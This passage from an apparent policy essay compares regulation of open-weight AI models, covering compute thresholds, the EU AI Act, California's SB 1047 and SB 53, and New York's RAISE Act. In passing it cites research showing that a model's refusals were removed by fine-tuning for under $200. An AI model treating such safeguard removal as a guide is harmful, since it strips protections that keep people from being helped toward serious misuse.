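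The executive branch had already moved towards licensing without a new law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for clearance before releasing it widely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*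 describes the result as voluntary in name only. The administration had still not published its framework by mid-October, and it was unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

Brooks had warned that licensing would fall hardest on open developers, but the first American models withdrawn under such controls were closed. They could be withdrawn only because Anthropic was able to switch them off. The same letter, sent to an open developer after release, would not have stopped copies already downloaded from running. A government that wants equal power over open models therefore has to act before they are published, which supports Brooks's prediction that licensing would affect open developers more.

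### Compute as a proxy for risk

Lawmakers have mostly decided which models to regulate by the number of operations used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. In its NTIA comment, Stability AI called such thresholds "coarse proxies for risk" because they measure the size of a training run, not what the model can do or how well existing defences would contain it.

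A standard approximation shows how coarse they are:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its open model V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so 37 billion is the number to use in the formula.

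- **Llama 3.1 405B:** 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25, above the EU line.
- **DeepSeek-V3:** 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24, below the EU line.

DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the computation used for the Llama model, but reported that V3 matched or beat it on most tests. DeepSeek then built R1 from V3 with comparatively little further training. So R1, the open release that most alarmed American legislators in early 2025, probably fell below the European threshold, while the older and generally weaker Llama model exceeded it.

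The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, set a higher threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). By the same calculation, neither the Llama model nor V3 would have met that definition.

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Stability AI cited research finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At the slower rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take a sixteenth as many three years later, or about 6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. Brooks used the coarseness of thresholds to argue against regulation. But a threshold that misses capable models is too lenient, so someone worried about those models could use the same numbers to argue for a lower threshold or compulsory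 tests.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A company can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure easily. More computation also tends to produce more capable models, and a high threshold exempts small developers. Tests can then identify which models above the threshold are dangerous. Brooks asked regulators to estimate a model's risk, subtract what existing safeguards prevent, decide whether the remainder justifies action and weigh the downsides of a restriction. Regulators can't do all that for every model on Hugging Face, so his procedure needs a filter like this too.

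A threshold based on test scores is not obviously better than one based on compute. Models with about seven billion parameters passed Gladstone's threshold of 70% on MMLU within months of its proposal, so its licence would soon have covered models that run on a laptop. Brooks also cited work suggesting that apparent sudden jumps in ability come from poor metrics, which would weaken the case for special caution about larger models. This is only partly reassuring, because even if a model improves smoothly at writing each line of an attack, the attack as a whole still either works or fails.

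### Three steps for the EU AI Act

Stability AI's most detailed attempt to change a law was in Europe, while Brooks led its policy team. The European Parliament promised to exempt open-source developers in the recitals of the draft AI Act it adopted in June 2023, but the binding text denied the exemption to foundation models, which are general models that others adapt for many tasks. Article 28b would have required anyone who released one to test it with independent experts, vet its training data, run a quality management system, register the model and keep its documentation for ten years. A volunteer who fine-tunes somebody else's model may never have seen the original data, so Article 28b was clearly an indirect restriction on open models.

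Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* proposed to replace these uniform duties with three questions:

1. **Is it a regulated model?** The definition would cover only models with enough capability and versatility, leaving out weather models and content filters.
2. **Is it on the market or in service?** Free and open sharing would not count as putting a model on the market unless it happened in the course of a commercial activity. It would not count as putting a model into service unless the developer intended it for a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring.
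3. **Is it meant for a high-risk system?** If so, Article 28b would apply in full. An open model on the market for other purposes would owe only "best efforts" towards general principles such as safety and transparency.

Regulators would infer the developer's intent from its public statements, contracts and financial interests. Stability AI also wanted the maker of a high-risk product to obtain the necessary documents before launch, so that an open developer would not have to support products it did not control or profit from.

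Basing obligations on intended use deals sensibly with accidents, because the risk of a faulty hiring tool depends on where somebody uses it. It hardly addresses misuse, because criminals can use a model in ways its developer did not intend. A laboratory could release a very capable model for research, intend no high-risk use and have almost no obligations, even if the model were good at hacking.

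### What open developers owe under the final Act

The final Act, adopted in 2024, classifies general-purpose models by capability instead of intended use. Developers of open models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. They must still adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model and the developer publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use.

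In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission interprets the Act's licence condition strictly. A model fails it if the licence bans commercial use or has a special rule for companies with very many users. The licence for one of the two FLUX.1 models that Black Forest Labs released for download in 2024 bans commercial use, and Llama 3.1's licence has a special rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Neither model therefore meets the condition, although both are open in Brooks's sense.

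The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, but a developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model, such as DeepSeek-V3, on other evidence. Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Legislators wrote in the recitals that regulators especially need to know about such models before open release, because compliance may be harder to secure afterwards.

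Brooks calls this kind of threshold a regulatory cliff because an open developer loses its exemption as soon as it crosses it. But an open developer can perform most of the duties that apply above the threshold. It can test a model before publishing it, much as Brooks later recommended. Reporting incidents is harder when the developer can't see how people use the model. Protecting published weights from theft would be pointless, and the EU's voluntary code of practice ends that commitment once the weights are public.

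The final text includes part of what Stability AI asked for. The definition of a general-purpose model requires real versatility, and open developers below the threshold do not have to write documentation for other companies' products. But legislators did not accept its argument that duties should depend on intended use. Others also sought relief. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others published joint proposals for open-source developers in July 2023, and that November the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models.

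The Commission's guidelines are even more lenient toward people who fine-tune models. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and even then only for the modification. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean training on more than about 5.2 trillion tokens. This threshold protects the volunteers whom Stability AI worried about. It also means that someone who spends $200 on removing a model's refusals has no developer's duties under these rules.

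The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply. Stability AI wanted most of an open developer's obligations to depend on the rules for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review.

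## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

The state bill that Brooks opposed most directly was California's SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers responsible for some of the harm that other people might do with their models, though it would not have banned open models. On 23 August 2024, while he still led public policy at Stability AI, Brooks (2024) argued in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill "requires the impossible from open-source developers". The legislature passed the bill within a week, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

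### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

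The most important clause forbade releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model's actions under little human supervision that would be a serious crime if a person committed them. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. The state attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

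Brooks wrote that SB 1047 would make California "the world's most extreme regulatory outlier". *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's 2026 comparison of nine frameworks, largely supports his claim. Even the EU legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered requiring a shutdown capability or imposing duties on computing providers, as the bill would have.

### Safeguards, tracing and shutdown

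Brooks objected to a requirement for "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against misuse and modification, because a developer that releases its weights openly has little control over what others do with them. The text the California Legislature passed required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections, which extended to derivatives only if they were "controlled by the developer". It defined derivatives to include unmodified copies, so this duty did not cover copies on other people's machines.

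Two other clauses come closer to what he feared. The duty to add safeguards before release and the ban on unreasonably risky releases both covered derivatives, whoever controlled them. Lermen and colleagues had removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200, so a careful developer would have had to consider what its model could do without refusals. If the model could help a novice cause mass casualties, the developer would probably have had to remove that ability or keep the weights closed. The bill therefore restricted open release, but only for models that dangerous.

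Brooks's objection about tracing is weaker. He wrote that developers would have to attribute an AI system's actions to the underlying model, which he compared to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The bill would have required only "reasonable care" to make attribution possible, "to the extent reasonably possible", and would not have required developers to monitor users. A developer of open models could have argued that little tracing is possible once others run the model and can remove its watermarks.

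Brooks objected to the shutdown requirement only in "earlier drafts" of the bill. He pointed out that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month and that no developer could recall those files. The final bill kept the requirement but limited it to training and to models and derivatives under the developer's control. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which gave the supporters' reading in August 2024, states that the requirement did not apply to released copies that other people run.

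One shutdown provision could still have affected users of open models. A company that rented a customer enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to be able to cut off that customer's resources, including those used only to run models. The company, though not the model's developer, could therefore have cut off a large business that served an open model from such a cluster.

### The $500 million threshold and the $10 million rule

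According to Brooks, developers would have had to "guarantee" that nobody could use their model to cause $500 million in economic losses, even after spending $10 million to modify it. The bill did not require a guarantee. Kohler (2024) recounts in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that an early draft required "reasonable assurance", which the legislature replaced with "reasonable care".

The $500 million threshold also did not apply to every kind of loss. Brooks gave the example of messaging apps that criminals use for fraud, but ordinary fraud committed with a model would not have counted unless a court found it as grave a threat to public safety as the listed harms. His point about cumulative harm was stronger, because the attorney general could have added up the damage from a "series of cyberattacks".

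The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Brooks's article doesn't mention this exclusion, which is close to the marginal-risk test he recommends. But other covered models did not count as sources, so a developer could not have relied on the exclusion by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same information.

The $10 million figure comes from the rule on fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties that came with it. Anyone who used less had no duties as a developer. That protected hobbyists and small businesses, but it left the original developer to consider what they might do. The original developer's exposure could even have gone beyond $10 million, because the fine-tuner had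 to pass both thresholds. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost:

(3 × 10^25 ÷ 10^26) × $100 million = $30 million

At that price, someone could have spent nearly $30 million on modifications without becoming the responsible developer.

The legislature seems to have made a drafting mistake. The bill defined a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, and at the same price per operation, this covers fine-tuning that costs between $10 million and $30 million but not the $200 fine-tuning that removes refusals. A court would probably have avoided that result, because the bill elsewhere required developers to test for the risks of modification in general.

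### Juries and a growing scope

Brooks thought the words "reasonable" and "appropriate" were too vague. He argued that developers would learn what they meant only when a jury decided at trial, so "few, if any" would release open models. Supporters replied in their summary that reasonable care is a common legal standard and that negligence law already requires it of everyone. This is a good answer, but it also means that open developers could still be sued over foreseeable harm after the veto.

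Under the bill, courts would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That last comparison could have hurt open developers. Most frontier developers keep their weights closed, so a court might have measured an open developer against precautions it cannot take, such as monitoring users. Brooks made a related complaint a year later in an essay for AI Frontiers, writing that closed developers' practices were setting the customs of the field. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability to users, so an open developer could not have protected itself through its licence.

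Wiener stressed that the bill would affect only future models from a few firms. Brooks answered that the computing power and money spent on training were growing severalfold each year, so harmless models would soon pass the thresholds. Cheaper computing would have had the opposite effect, because the bill covered only models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

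According to CSIS, Epoch AI estimates that only three models had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations by May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The count may miss some models, because companies often don't disclose how much compute they use for training. Still, SB 1047 would have covered far fewer models than Brooks's warning suggested.

### Replies from Wiener and Bengio

Wiener maintained that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open-source", a claim that Brooks quoted to dispute. According to Kohler, Wiener pointed to the fine-tuning threshold and to the amendments that limited key duties to models the developer controls. He also wanted to act before anything went wrong, saying "Let's just get out ahead of it" in a quote reported in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

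His claim about open source was too strong, since the ban on unreasonably risky releases would have stopped some open models. Yoshua Bengio defended the bill without denying this. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange, Bengio wrote that people were using one open model at a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its terms of use, and that "we can never go back". For open models much more advanced than those of 2024, he expected compliance to require far more than terms of service that forbid illegal activity. He thought a democratic process should decide how much risk is acceptable, so that the most reckless company would not decide for everyone.

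Google and OpenAI opposed the bill alongside Meta, while Anthropic gave it measured support, so companies didn't split by whether their models were open or closed. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, like Brooks, thought the bill would harm open development. She warned that people would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might switch off, though the final text didn't require developers to be able to shut down downloaded copies.

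### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave reasons that partly match Brooks's. He objected to regulating models by cost and computation instead of actual risk. He also wanted rules to account for where people deploy a system and whether it handles sensitive data or critical decisions, much as Stability AI had proposed in Europe, and he asked for policy based on empirical evidence.

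But Newsom did not endorse Brooks's main argument when he vetoed SB 1047, and he did not mention open models. He worried that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". That is an argument for covering more models, whereas Brooks feared the bill would come to cover too many. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought the state might have to act alone.

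### Liability and the "regulatory cliff"

In May 2025, after leaving Stability AI, Brooks returned to the subject of liability on the podcast by Frazier and colleagues. He said some state bills would demand a level of "visibility, control, and custody" that open developers can't have. He was less worried about rules that only required developers to report their test results.

In an August 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Brooks criticised attempts in California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont to codify or expand developers' liability when others misuse or modify their models. Many of these proposals exempted models that cost little or used little computation. Brooks argued that they created the same "regulatory cliff" as the EU's threshold, because a developer just above the line faces liability of unknown size and has no clear way to comply. He added that courts, agencies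 and legislators disagree widely about what counts as acceptable risk or reasonable care.

Brooks did not name the bills, so his criticism is hard to check state by state. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act two months earlier. Much like SB 1047, it prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The AI Alliance, an association that supports open-source AI, predicted that RAISE would effectively block the release of frontier open models in New York, according to the group's summary of its letter.

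That version of RAISE was more favorable to developers than Brooks's description suggests. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the Act attributed harm caused by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions would have helped the developer of an open model that played a minor part in someone else's crime, but they would have helped less if the developer knew before release that people could easily turn the model into a weapon.

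Brooks would allow restrictions on models that pose an unacceptable risk. That standard is also close to the SB 1047 clause he opposed, which would have blocked a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The disagreement is mainly about who judges the risk and how confident they must be. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to judge first, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court.

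### SB 53, RAISE and the duties Brooks would accept

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which replaced most of SB 1047's demands with disclosure. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Brooks draws the same distinction. Speaking for Black Forest Labs in *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, a 2026 interview with Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm a16z, he called the trajectory from SB 1047 to SB 53 "the right one". He welcomed targeted disclosure of risk assessments and tests, but said he was not endorsing either bill. He opposes laws that define acceptable risk, because closed developers can comply with them more easily than open ones.

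New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The new text dropped the deployment ban and the annual audit and adopted much of SB 53's wording, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). RAISE and SB 53 now both put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

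The laws compare as follows with the three duties that Brooks would accept for frontier developers.

| Duty Brooks would accept | SB 53 | RAISE as signed, December 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Optional; developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part | Yearly outside audit of compliance | Optional, as in SB 53; audit dropped |
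| Findings shared with government institutes | Published summaries; assessments of internal use go to the state emergency office | Safety protocol goes to the attorney general and the homeland security division | Published summaries; assessments of internal use go to a new office in the financial regulator |
| Documented release decision | Published framework explains how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before deployment | Developer keeps test records and may not release a model with an unreasonable risk | Same framework as SB 53; ban dropped |

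Brooks's proposal is stricter on outside evaluation than the final California and New York laws. He would require outside evaluators to examine a model before release, whereas the two states only require large developers to disclose the extent to which they used such evaluators. He also wanted developers to share findings with specialist bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither state requires that, although CSIS reports that the Center has voluntary agreements with five large companies to test their models before release.

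An earlier draft of SB 53 was closer to his third duty. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), if a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for the release, how it made the decision and the limits of its assessments. The committee also proposed annual outside audits from 2030. The final law doesn't require audits or an explanation of why a developer released a particular model. It does require developers to publish their general method for making release decisions and a summary of their risk assessments.

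Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law was the first in the country to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. They will check compliance with the Act and the company's internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. These audits differ from what Brooks proposed, because a company can follow its own safety framework and still release a dangerous model.

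These disclosure laws mostly suit open developers. A company can write a framework and a report before it publishes any weights, and SB 53's security provision covers only unreleased weights. Incident reporting is harder for open developers. Hochul's signing memo allows for this by letting them describe the limits of what they know when an unaffiliated person has modified the model, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

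The new laws are less clear than SB 1047 about whether they cover people who fine-tune models. SB 1047 exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. SB 53 and the amended RAISE count fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the laws cover them. Someone who lightly fine-tunes an open model that already exceeds the threshold might have to publish a basic transparency report, though the heavier duties apply only to companies above a minimum revenue.

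Black Forest Labs has shown that a small developer can test a model and document a release. Before releasing its open FLUX.2 models, it worked with a partner to measure how easily people could use them to make sexual deepfakes or child abuse images. The company reported less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as in other leading open image models. Brooks and his colleague Adam Chen told a16z that the company did this work with four lawyers and a tiny policy team. These are the company's own figures, and Brooks concedes that others can still undo some of the safeguards.

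### Open releases since the veto

Brooks predicted that SB 1047 would bring open innovation "to a grinding halt". The bill was vetoed, so nobody can test this directly, but its thresholds suggest that he exaggerated. Neither Llama 3.1 405B nor DeepSeek-V3 reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations, so their developers would still have been free to publish them.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and open releases have continued. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to Raschka, whose December comparison of open models also included Amazon's Ergo. This is good evidence that a disclosure law need not stop open release. But it is weak evidence about the effects of liability, which SB 53 left out, and none of the three models that Epoch AI placed above SB 53's threshold came from Moonshot or Amazon.

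American companies had also become more cautious before any of these laws took effect. By August 2025 Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. In AI Frontiers, Brooks cited this alongside OpenAI's decision to keep its open model weaker than its closed ones, and blamed a precautionary consensus among the companies. If he is right, defeating state liability bills would remove one obstacle to releasing frontier models openly, but the companies would still be reluctant to do it.
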